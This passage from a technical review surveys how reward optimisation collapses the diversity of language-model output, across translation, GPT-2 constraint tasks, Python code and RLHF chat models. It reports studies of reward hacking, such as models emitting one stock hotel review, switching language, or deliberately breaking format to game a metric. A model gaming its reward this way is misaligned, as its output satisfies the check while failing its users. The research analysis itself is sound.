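Early results with learned metrics in translation were encouraging. BLEURT scores a translation against a human reference, using a network trained partly on human ratings. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used it as a reward and had people compare translations into English from German, Russian and Japanese. Training on BLEURT lowered BLEU, but the translations left out less of the source's meaning and in some cases were also more adequate overall.

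*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* tested six metrics as rewards for minimum risk training, in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. Each translation model first learned from human translations and then trained on a single metric. BERTScore matches words by the similarity of their network representations, and BARTScore uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. COMET and UniTE, like BLEURT, learned from human ratings. The table covers English to German and shows each model at the point where its own metric was highest. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

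| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT produced the same hotel review, apart from one capital letter, for 36% of the 3,003 test sentences. One version appeared 689 times and the other 386 times. The review begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens", roughly "the hotel's location was basically excellent", and goes on to praise the staff. It scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

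This study measured diversity across inputs directly, using the entropy of how often each output sentence occurred. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55, which matches log₂ 3,003, the value when all 3,003 sentences are different. The model trained on BLEURT had an entropy of 6.58, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. The review is mostly grammatical German, apart from a doubled syllable in "hilfehilfsbereit", so a reader who saw a single output without its source might not notice much wrong.

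Training on BARTScore did cruder damage. The model's two most common German-to-English outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated many times, the kind of loop that Holtzman and colleagues had found in GPT-2 without reward training. The researchers trace the hotel reviews to the translation data, which contained many similar reviews, and suggest that BLEURT's training data had the same imbalance. They suspect that BARTScore favours repetition because simple, repeated words are easy for a language model to predict.

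Whether training on BLEURT caused collapse depended on the language. It also did so for English to Chinese, but in all three directions into English it raised COMET and UniTE scores as well. This agrees with the encouraging results of 2021, which were also for translation into English. BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 training steps on English to German but peaked after 100 on German to English, and most of the sound metrics peaked within a few hundred. A long, steady rise in the reward could therefore be a sign that the policy is exploiting a flaw in it.

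### Scores without a reference translation

Quality-estimation models rate a translation using only the source sentence, without a reference translation. This makes them attractive as rewards, because training then needs only text in the source language. The drawback is that a wrong translation can't be checked against a reference.

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled eight translations of each sentence and trained the translation model to imitate the one that the quality-estimation model rated highest. For one Chinese phrase, the quality-estimation model gave the correct English translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", a reward of 2.84. It gave 5.60 to the same line followed by five invented rules, such as never to drink alone, and 4.58 to a translation into German instead of English.

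Such errors were rare early in training and became more common later. The worst case involved NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, working with English, Ukrainian and Czech. The reward rose while the BLEURT score, which the researchers used here only to judge quality, fell from the start.

| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after reward training | BLEURT with error filter | COMET before | COMET after reward training |
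|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 71.1 | 64.7 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found many in the wrong language. For Czech to Ukrainian, COMET, which does use a reference translation, rose by 16.5 points even though BLEURT fell by 13.3. They suggest that COMET shared a weakness with COMET-QE, the related model that supplied the reward. The failure also depended on the translation model, since Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gained 11.0 BLEURT points from the same reward on the same language pairs.

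The filter in the table rejected candidates that were in the wrong language or out of proportion to the source in length. It could not detect invented content in a fluent translation of normal length. Professional translators compared the filtered Llama model with its starting model, and rated the filtered model's translations at least as good in 92.5% of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese into English. The test did not include the unfiltered model or the language pairs with the worst failures.

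### Large translation models since 2025

Most recent systems train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and weights each one by how far its reward lies from the group's average:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a growing number of studies that apply GRPO to translation with large language models, several of which use COMET or a related metric in the reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a small error in the metric can affect training as much as a large one.

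*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. The reward was MetricX, a leading quality-estimation model with scores from −25 to 0. The model being trained was supposed to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, while a Chinese output that contained the translation twice scored −2.91. The gap is small on a 25-point scale, but in a group of these two outputs, the formula gives the Korean one +1 and the Chinese one −1. A Chinese version with an invented ending scored higher than either, at −2.05.

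When Liu and colleagues trained models on quality estimation alone, some models repeated the source sentence, which the metric could score as perfect. So they added a reward for matching each source word with a word in the translation. This discouraged omissions and additions but favoured words copied from the source, which led to sentences that mixed languages. An ordinary language detector did not reliably catch these, so they added a tool that finds and masks the foreign segments.

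With all these parts in place, the average BLEU of one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 17.27 to 19.49 over 1,414 translation directions. Its average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, the Google model used as judge, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Fine-tuning on the best of 32 sampled translations, chosen by the same combined reward, reached a BLEU of 18.82, which means that much of the BLEU gain did not require GRPO.

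Other reports describe similar faults:

- In *MO-GRPO* (2025), a Llama model translating from English to Chinese produced non-Chinese output 14.7% of the time before training and 68.7% after ordinary GRPO on two rewards, one of which it could exploit by switching language. After the researchers closed that gap in the reward, the figure was 1.2%.
- *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes repetitive output late in training, with a risk of collapse. The reward combined a learned metric, the judgement of another language model and a check on terminology. The developers added a penalty for repetition.
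- In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training on COMET or a related quality-estimation metric alone led to vague paraphrases and copied source words, and BLEU fell rapidly.
- *R1-T1* (2025) describes a possible loophole in a reward that combines COMET with a check on format. If the translation would score very low, the model may deliberately break the format to avoid the lowest score.

These models fail more conspicuously than BLEU-trained systems. Google's raters had seen no difference in quality after BLEU training, and Choshen and colleagues had mainly found that probability became more concentrated. A translation in the wrong language shares few words with a reference, so it scores badly on BLEU, but a learned metric that compares meanings across languages may rate it highly. The new studies mostly measure output in the wrong language, length, copying and repetition. These measures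 do not show how much a model's translations of the same sentence vary, and the entropy figures for BLEURT concern variety across different sentences.

### How far the safeguards worked

Combining metrics worked well against the hotel reviews. When *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* used BLEURT and BERTScore together as the reward, the entropy of the output sentences returned to 11.55, the same as for human translations, and COMET and UniTE scores rose. BLEURT with COMET had the same effect on entropy. *Translation with Thought* likewise added BLEU to COMET. A combination helps only if its metrics have different faults. The BLEURT study found that metrics built on the same pre-trained network tended to move together, and in He and colleagues' experiment, COMET rose along with a closely related reward while the translations got worse. The way GRPO combines the rewards also matters, since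 the variant tested in *MO-GRPO*, designed to balance several objectives, cut non-Chinese output to 5.6% even with the exploitable reward.

Early stopping works when quality rises before it falls and a measure other than the reward can locate the peak. He et al. saw this pattern in two of their four settings. In the Ukrainian and Czech case with NLLB-200, BLEURT fell from the beginning, so no later checkpoint was worth keeping. In the BLEURT study, stopping before the collapse raised the metrics trained on human ratings more than mixing in next-word prediction did, but it lowered BLEU and BERTScore. The mixture, with 40% or 60% of the weight on the reward, kept those two scores steady.

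The strongest evidence for the KL penalty comes from removing or weakening it. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it, their model produced gibberish. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened it, human preference for their policies' summaries peaked and then fell. Neither result identifies a safe value in advance, since finding the peak required new human comparisons. Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 and still relied on their additional rewards to keep the model in the right language. A penalty also cannot correct what labellers prefer. Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarisers with one throughout, and the summarisers still copied whole sentences from almost every news article.

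## 2020–2022: controlled text and Python code, where collapse was measured directly

A learned reward is sometimes wrong about quality, so when a model trained on one gets worse, the cause could be the reward's errors or the maximisation itself. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Naver Labs Europe reduced this uncertainty by using mostly rewards that a few lines of code can compute exactly, such as whether a text contains the word "Vampire" or whether a Python function compiles. They also tracked diversity and distance from the reference model throughout training, which most of the studies on summaries, translation and dialogue had not done.

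### Words, topics and sentiment in GPT-2

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 17 separate tasks. In nine of them, every text had to contain a given word. Before training, "US" occurred in about 7 of every 1,000 of GPT-2's texts, and "Vampire" in only about 9 of every 100,000. Four tasks required at least one word from a list on a topic such as politics or kitchens. In the other four, a classifier had to judge the text positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait. The reward φ(x) was 1 if a text met the requirement and 0 otherwise. The training used no prompts, so diversity here means variety within a single pool of texts.

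The first training method was REINFORCE with φ as the reward. The second was PPO with the same reward and a KL penalty, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues. The third, distribution matching, did not maximise a reward but aimed at a target distribution:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\varphi(x)$$

Z is the share of GPT-2's texts that meet the requirement. The target is GPT-2 with the failing texts removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion, so it loses only the variety that the requirement rules out. Its KL divergence from GPT-2 is ln(1/Z), the smallest possible for a model that always meets the requirement. For "Vampire", this is 9.3 nats.

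It is possible to sample from this target by running GPT-2 and discarding texts that fail the constraint, but getting one text containing "Vampire" would take about 11,000 attempts. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a model to approximate the target. They also ran REINFORCE with the product π₀(x)φ(x) as the reward, which is higher for texts that GPT-2 is already more likely to generate.

The results are averages over the 17 tasks. REINFORCE with φ alone reached its highest success rate early, but it moved very far from GPT-2, with low Distinct-1 and very high Self-BLEU. The KL-penalised model met the requirement slightly more often than the distribution-matching model, but its texts were less varied and its training was much less stable. Distribution matching stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall, but some of its texts still failed the requirement when training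 stopped.

Khalifa and colleagues calculated Distinct-1 within each text, so it measures repetition within a text, while Self-BLEU measures repetition across texts. A model can fail on one and not the other, as in these examples from the "very positive" task. The paper trims each text to 15 tokens.

| Training | Example | Copies among 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance" | 1 |
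| REINFORCE, product reward | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 10,000 |
| KL penalty | The same sentence | 4,418 |
| KL penalty | A text beginning "Be the first to know." | 3,560 |
| Distribution matching | "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable" | 1 |

REINFORCE degraded the text most crudely on the "Vampire" task, where its samples consisted almost entirely of that word. One sample, "The" followed by "Vampire" again and again, occurred 1,576 times. On the "Wikileaks" task, the model wrote strings such as "from Wikileaks from of Wikileaks by Wikileaks".

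A text with one "Vampire" gets the same reward as a text with twenty, but a model that makes the word likely at every position is less likely to omit it. If each word of a 25-word text has a 10% chance of being "Vampire", the text has a 93% chance of containing it. Raising the chance for each word to 20% raises this to 99.6%. Each update also raises the probability of every word in a successful text, including the superfluous copies, and φ does not measure grammar. The model therefore exploited the reward even though the reward was always correct about whether the word was present.

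Two sentences made up 80% of the KL-penalised model's output, almost certainly because training had not reached the optimum. As derived earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps texts with equal rewards in their original proportions. All the texts that the classifier accepted as very positive had a reward of 1, so at the optimum the sentence about journalism would be no more common, relative to the other accepted texts, than it was in GPT-2. Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar lack of diversity under the KL penalty in 5 of the 17 tasks.

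Rare words also made exploration difficult. GPT-2 used "Wikileaks" in about 8 of every 100,000 texts, and the KL-penalised runs had batches of 256, so at first only about one batch in 49 would contain a rewarded text. The paper prints eight samples from the KL-penalised run on this task, and none contains the word. Distribution matching used batches of 2,048, eight times as large, so part of its advantage may have come from having more text in each update.

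Khalifa and colleagues tried plain imitation to investigate why distribution matching fell short of a 100% success rate. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of these by next-word prediction. When the loss on held-out texts was lowest, only 56% of the new model's texts contained the word. The share rose further only as the model began to memorise its training texts. GPT-2 therefore had trouble learning the requirement without losing variety, even with examples drawn directly from the target distribution.

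A target distribution can also specify proportions. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and distribution matching with a target of 50% raised this to about 36%. When four profession targets were set at once, the share of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% (target 40%), and the share of athletes fell from 19.5% to 11.9% (target 10%).

Khalifa and colleagues did not test a reward-trained model on the biographies, because a reward for writing about women is highest when every biography is about a woman. That is true of reward alone, but adding a KL penalty changes the optimum. The formula for the new optimum has the same form as their target, and a penalty weight β of about 0.4 would put it at 50% women.

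### Rewarding Python functions for compiling

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, applied the same approach to code. They extracted 713,000 compilable Python functions, each shorter than 128 tokens, from files on GitHub and trained a model with the architecture of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on most of them. Yet only 56% of the functions the model generated compiled. The most common error, in 30% of all samples, was Python's generic "invalid syntax".

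The reward b(x) was 1 if a function compiled and 0 if it didn't. The test was the one that Python's interactive shell uses, which covers syntax and never runs the body of the function. A function can therefore pass while calling things that do not exist. (Later code models earn their reward by passing tests, which is a stricter check.)

Korbak and colleagues trained one model on b(x) alone, one on the product π₀(x)b(x), and one by distribution matching, for 250 updates each. To see what each objective favours, suppose the reference model can write only three functions that compile, F1, F2 and F3, and one that does not. With the probabilities below, its output compiles 56% of the time, the same rate as the real model's.

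| Policy | F1 | F2 | F3 | Broken | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Best for reward b | Any split | Any split | Any split | 0 | 0.58 or more |
| Best for the product reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Target distribution | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.58 |

The reward b is the same for every function that compiles, so a policy that always writes F3 scores as well as a varied policy whose functions all compile. In the experiment, training on this reward quickly produced a large increase in the share of functions that compiled. The functions also became much shorter and simpler, and most had only one line. One printed sample is a method called "get" whose whole body is "return self.handler.identifier".

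The paper gives no reason for the shortening, but longer functions are more likely to contain an error. If each line has a 10% chance of a syntax error, one line compiles 90% of the time, five lines 59% and ten lines 35%. For a model that has not mastered the syntax, stopping early is an easy way to raise the reward. As with "Vampire", the reward was an accurate measure of one thing but left out something else that matters, here whether the function does anything substantial.

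With the product reward, the share of functions that compiled stayed flat and then rose quickly to 100%. By then the model was writing only one function, a short method called "set_OwnerId" that adds one parameter to a query. For functions that compile, the product reward equals the reference model's probability, so it is highest for the function that was most probable before training. Training then raises that function's probability until the model writes nothing else.

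This reward also strongly favours short functions, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the reference model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a 20-token function has a probability of about 0.01 and a 100-token function about 0.0000000002, so the reward for the shorter function is more than 50 million times as large.

This is the clearest experimental match for the derivation of distribution collapse. The product reward has a single best output, and training found an output of the predicted kind, which is valid code that would look fine on its own. The same thing happened with the 10,000 identical sentences about journalism. The objective did not require the collapse under b and φ, since many outputs tie under those rewards.

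### Shorter programs that looked more diverse

The usual diversity measures did not detect the damage from the compile reward. Distinct-1 and Self-BLEU both improved as the functions shrank to one line. Korbak and colleagues concluded that the shorter functions had probably inflated the scores.

The effect of length on Distinct-n, described earlier, is noticeable even in short functions. Suppose a method's header contains "def", a name and "self", and each line of its body contains "self" and two new names. With a one-line body, five of the six tokens are different, so the score is 0.83. With a five-line body, 13 of the 18 tokens are different, so the score is 0.72, even though the longer method contains more distinct names.

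Self-BLEU has a related weakness, because overlaps become rarer when every function in the pool is short. Korbak and colleagues counted sequences of up to five tokens. A function of 10 tokens contains only six five-token sequences, compared with 96 in a function of 100 tokens, so each short function has far fewer sequences to match against. The model also no longer writes the long functions that contained repeated boilerplate, which reduces overlap further.

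The generated code fell well below its original size, both in characters and in nodes of the syntax tree, the branching structure of statements and expressions that Python builds when it reads a program. Korbak and colleagues also counted how often each token occurred in 1,000 samples from each model. The range of tokens narrowed greatly under the compile reward and collapsed almost completely under the product reward. They counted breaches of Python's style guide per character, not per function, to avoid the same bias towards short functions.

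The bias reverses when a reward makes text longer, as happened with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. A change in either diversity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports length.

Distribution matching was the only method that steadily raised the share of functions that compiled while moving closer to the target. It preserved the original model's diversity, and its functions became only slightly shorter and simpler. The model also became slightly better at predicting human-written functions, as measured by held-out perplexity. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the model learned something about its training data from the compile check that it had not learned from next-token prediction. They expect this benefit to shrink with longer training and more data.

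The experiment had no KL penalty, so it does not show that code needs distribution matching. The target was only 0.58 nats from the reference model, a far smaller move than the "Vampire" task required, so a penalty might have been enough. The method as published also could not handle prompts during training, because Z would differ for each prompt.

### How distribution matching trains a model

Distribution matching minimises the KL divergence from the target p to the policy π_θ, averaged over the target's texts. The part that depends on the policy is the average of −ln π_θ(x), so the gradient is

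$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(p,\pi_\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

This is next-word training on texts from p, which the trainer can't sample directly. Write P(x) for the unscaled target, π₀(x)b(x), so that p(x) = P(x)/Z. The trainer can then sample from any convenient model q and correct for the difference with a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(p,\pi_\theta)=-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

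At the start, q is a copy of the reference model. Whenever the policy comes closer to the target than q is, a copy of the policy replaces q. Without these replacements, training on the "Vampire" task would progress slowly, because almost every sample would have a weight of zero.

The update resembles REINFORCE with P(x)/q(x) as the reward. When q equals the reference model, this weight is b(x), so the first update is the same as under the compile reward. The two methods diverge once q starts to follow the policy. Suppose, in the small example above, q and the policy both give F1, F2, F3 and the broken function probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The compile reward is still 1 for each of the three working functions, but the weights P(x)/q(x) are 0.375 for F1, 1.6 for F2 and 2 for F3. A function's weight falls as its probability under q rises, so training shifts probability back to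 functions that the policy now produces too rarely.

In Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, the researchers noticed that this estimate is as noisy as that of REINFORCE, and borrowed the usual remedy of subtracting an average. When samples come from the policy itself, the average weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{P(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)}\right]=\sum_x P(x)=Z$$

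In the example, Z is 0.56. Subtracting it leaves weights of −0.185 for F1, +1.04 for F2, +1.44 for F3 and −0.56 for the broken function, which the original version would have ignored. Once the policy matches the target, every function it can produce has a weight of exactly zero, so the updates stop.

The 2022 study compared the original and improved versions of distribution matching with REINFORCE and the KL penalty on six requirements for words, topics or sentiment. It also tested both versions on four tasks that specified proportions. REINFORCE again met the requirements quickly but lost diversity on both Distinct-1 and Self-BLEU. The KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, but diversity still dropped and training was very unstable. Both versions of distribution matching kept their diversity, and the improved one also met the requirements slightly more often. The paper reports no error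 bars for these comparisons, on the grounds that results varied very little between random seeds.

On the task that required "amazing", the improved version needed 1 million samples with batches of 256 before half its texts contained the word, and 4 million with batches of 2,048. The original version never reached 50% with batches of 256. The 2020 comparison used batches of 2,048 for the original version and 256 for its competitors. With equal batch sizes, the original version's success rates might have looked considerably worse, although nothing suggests that its competitors' texts would have been more varied.

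The 2022 paper also corrected the group's 2021 claim that the KL-penalty approach had no explicit notion of an optimal policy. It derives the optimum given earlier and concludes that KL-penalised training is itself a form of distribution matching, with the divergence taken in the other direction, from the policy to its target.

The direction of the KL divergence may explain why the KL-penalised models lost more variety in practice than their optimum implies. If the policy in the small example collapses onto F1, the divergence from the target to the policy is infinite, because the policy can no longer produce F2 or F3. The divergence from the policy to the target is only 0.62, because it averages only over what the policy still writes. The KL penalty for a collapsed policy is therefore modest, and since the policy never samples the missing functions, it gets no signal that would bring them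 back.

### Seven papers cited as evidence of degeneration

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues cite seven papers, each on a different kind of task, to support their claim that maximising reward reduces fluency and diversity in practice. Two are the Naver studies above, and four are earlier papers on translation, summaries, video captions and dialogue. In the seventh, Pradyumna Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write story plots that lead to a chosen ending.

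| Paper and cited task | What it measured | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues, translation | Entropy of the next token, which fell from 3.45 to 2.82 | Partly: probability became concentrated, but the study measured neither fluency nor variety among translations |
| Paulus and colleagues, summarisation | Human ratings of readability, which fell from 6.76 to 4.18 | Partly: a clear loss of fluency, but no measure of diversity |
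| Tambwekar and colleagues, story generation | How often plots reached the chosen ending, and how plausible readers found the order of events; both improved | Not at all, on these measures |
| Pasunuru and Bansal, video captioning | Human comparisons of coherence, with no significant difference | Partly: only in a remark, without figures, about repetitive phrases under one reward |
| Jaques and colleagues, dialogue | Human ratings of fluency and diversity, with and without a KL penalty | Partly: fluency was clearly worse without the penalty, but learning from a fixed batch of chats may have contributed |
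| Korbak and colleagues, code generation | KL divergence, token frequencies, program length and syntax-tree size | Directly: one reward led to a single program and another mostly to one-line functions |
| Khalifa and colleagues, removing bias | KL divergence, Distinct-1, Self-BLEU and counts of identical texts | Directly, but on tasks other than the one cited |

The last row contains a small citation error. Khalifa and colleagues' evidence of collapse comes from their 17 tasks on words, topics and sentiment. They also worked on removing bias, but they trained only distribution-matching models for it, so there was no reward-trained model that could degenerate.

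The two papers that directly support the claim are also not independent of each other or of the 2022 paper that cites them. They come from the same laboratory and share two authors, and Tomasz Korbak is the first author of both the code study and the 2022 paper. Both studies set out to show the advantages of distribution matching, so the researchers had a reason to include rewards that fail badly. The product reward, for example, is a test case that few developers would choose for a real system.

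Another weakness of the evidence about fluency is that much of it comes from flawed rewards. The readability ratings are of text from models trained on ROUGE, and the repeated "Vampire" came from a reward that ignored grammar. Even when Korbak and colleagues' code model collapsed completely, it wrote a good function.

The list omits Wang and Chan's 2019 study of captions, which is better evidence on diversity. It directly measured how much captions varied for a single input, used a reward that captioning researchers had adopted for ordinary reasons, and came from a different group.

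## 2022–2026: chat assistants and the training step that narrows them

Developers usually turn a base model, which is trained only to predict the next word, into a chat assistant in two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, continues that training on example answers. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model with a reward based on human preferences, as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries.

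Assistants tend to give less varied answers than base models. Many accounts blame the reward step, but the evidence for blaming that step alone is weaker than they suggest. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a summary on gwern.net, is one such account, and describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of learning from preferences. "Mode collapse" is another name for distribution collapse.

### A model whose favourite number was 97

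In 2022 *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that followed instructions, strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. An older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Across various wordings of the request, the probability of text-davinci-002's most likely number ranged from about 10% to 70%.

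The model also answered questions such as "are bugs real?" by explaining that there was no one answer, often giving each successive word a probability above 99%. When the author altered a sentence halfway through, the model usually incorporated the change but still concluded that the answer was up to the individual. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense. Training had therefore done more than sharpen the base model's probabilities, as Luo and Shakhnarovich had found with captions. However, the stock answer was less dominant than the post implied. A reader who entered the question on its own got replies that began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "There", usually followed by "is no simple answer", 36% of the time.

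The post's title originally named RLHF as the cause. Its author then learned that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on this model, and OpenAI's documentation soon confirmed this. The company had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Over several months before the correction, the author had discussed the model's oddities "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none had objected. A model can therefore become this narrow without itself being trained against a reward, so narrow answers are not evidence of such training.

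The correction does not rule out human preferences as a cause of the narrowing, however. Keeping only top-rated answers reweights them by their chance of getting that rating, much as Khalifa and colleagues' target distribution reweighted GPT-2's texts. If one answer has a 60% chance of a top rating and another has a 20% chance, the ratio of the first to the second triples. OpenAI also drew the answers from several of its models, some of which may have been trained with RLHF.

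*rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a 2023 reply from researchers at the company Conjecture, examined text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model had no such preference for 97. On another request for a random number, code-davinci-002, the base model for both versions, had the lowest entropy of the three, but the models' order was not consistent across four prompts. These entropies are uncertain because OpenAI's interface did not report the probability of every token. The researchers also acknowledged later contrary evidence from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where RLHF had made the model's probabilities less reliable as measures of its uncertainty.

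A commenter on the reply objected that next-word entropy can miss a collapse. The commenter cited a model that OpenAI had over-optimised for positive sentiment. Its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the opening, but the wording before that could have varied as much as in any other story.

### Next words and whole answers

A model can have high entropy because its wording varies, even if its content does not. Suppose one model always tells the same story but chooses at random between two wordings at each of five points. It can write 32 different texts, and its entropy is 3.5 nats. Another model picks one of four plots at random and always tells each plot in the same words, so its entropy is 1.4 nats. The first model has higher entropy, but most readers would call the second more varied.

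In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a series of models under controlled conditions. After each step, they measured how spread out the next-token predictions were and how much the complete outputs varied. Supervised fine-tuning and the reward step affected the two measures differently, so researchers who use only one measure could blame the wrong step. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite this work as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

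Alignment, the training that turns a model into an assistant, greatly reduces the diversity of next tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible continuations at each point in a text. It often fell as a text went on, and in aligned models it was much lower from the first words. Alignment reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and by up to about 10 in some cases. If the branching factor is read as the exponential of entropy, a factor of 2 to 5 is a loss of 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token.

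These figures compare models before and after the whole alignment process, so they cannot show which step was responsible. The same limitation applies to *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024), which sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less able to write from different points of view. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* concerns a different kind of diversity, a model's ability to imitate a population of people who associate words with different colours or disagree about which concepts are similar.

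### The same summariser before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made a cleaner comparison. They began with supervised fine-tuning of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human summaries. They then trained the supervised model with PPO against a reward model, using a KL penalty weight of 0.05. A third system, best-of-16, sampled 16 summaries from the supervised model, without further training, and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest. For instruction following, they used models that another group had trained in a similar way.

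To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. One measure was a version of Distinct-n corrected for length. Another used Sentence-BERT, a network that represents sentences as vectors, to estimate how much the summaries differed in meaning. The third was based on whether sentences contradicted or implied one another.

Diversity among outputs for the same input was much lower after RLHF on the word-based and meaning-based measures. Diversity across inputs was also lower, but by much less. Neither differed meaningfully on the contradiction measure. The trends were the same in five sizes of another model, OPT. Because the RLHF model started as a copy of the supervised one, the reward step must have caused the difference.

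Best-of-16 was about as varied across inputs as the supervised model, or more so, on the first two measures, so the reward model's preferences alone do not explain the across-input loss. Best-of-16 is also a gentler intervention, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the model it samples, by the formula Stiennon and colleagues used. The per-input comparison did not include best-of-16, so it does not show whether selection without training would have made summaries of the same post more alike.

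Many later papers cite this study as evidence about chat assistants, but Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following, the task closest to chat. They suspected that their measures, which suit short texts, were at fault, and noted that RLHF models write longer answers. They may be right, but the study's evidence of lost diversity still comes only from summaries.

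Increasing the weight of the KL penalty lowered performance, as expected, but surprisingly it also lowered per-input diversity. At the theoretical optimum, a policy trained with a very strong KL penalty matches the reference model, which here was the more varied supervised model. The result suggests that the runs were not close to that optimum.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well the models handled unfamiliar inputs, using GPT-4 to judge each output against a reference answer. RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts, on all three sets of instructions, and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. Its advantage held up best on the least familiar set of instructions, those with several steps. The researchers concluded that developers face a trade-off between generalisation and diversity.

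The evidence from news articles is thin. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the supervised model's 8% of the time, whereas human labellers preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. Later work also casts doubt on whether good generalisation requires a reward step. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), supervised training with varied prompts matched or beat reward training on two decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised training can generalise better than reward training if it uses a well-mixed dataset and an equal sampling budget.

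### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of diversity through 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. They used 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested moral questions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the same settings for every version.

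Two of the three lineages, called Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then a reward stage based on automatic checks. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the preference loss described earlier, it replaces the reward with

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

and adjusts the policy directly. In theory, its best policy is the same as that of RLHF with a KL penalty, so DPO counts as a form of reward optimisation here. The third lineage, RL-Zero, applied automatic rewards straight to the base model.

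Think's supervised data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources. The table gives the average diversity of meaning per input as a percentage of the base model's, and the change at each stage in percentage points.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Automatic rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
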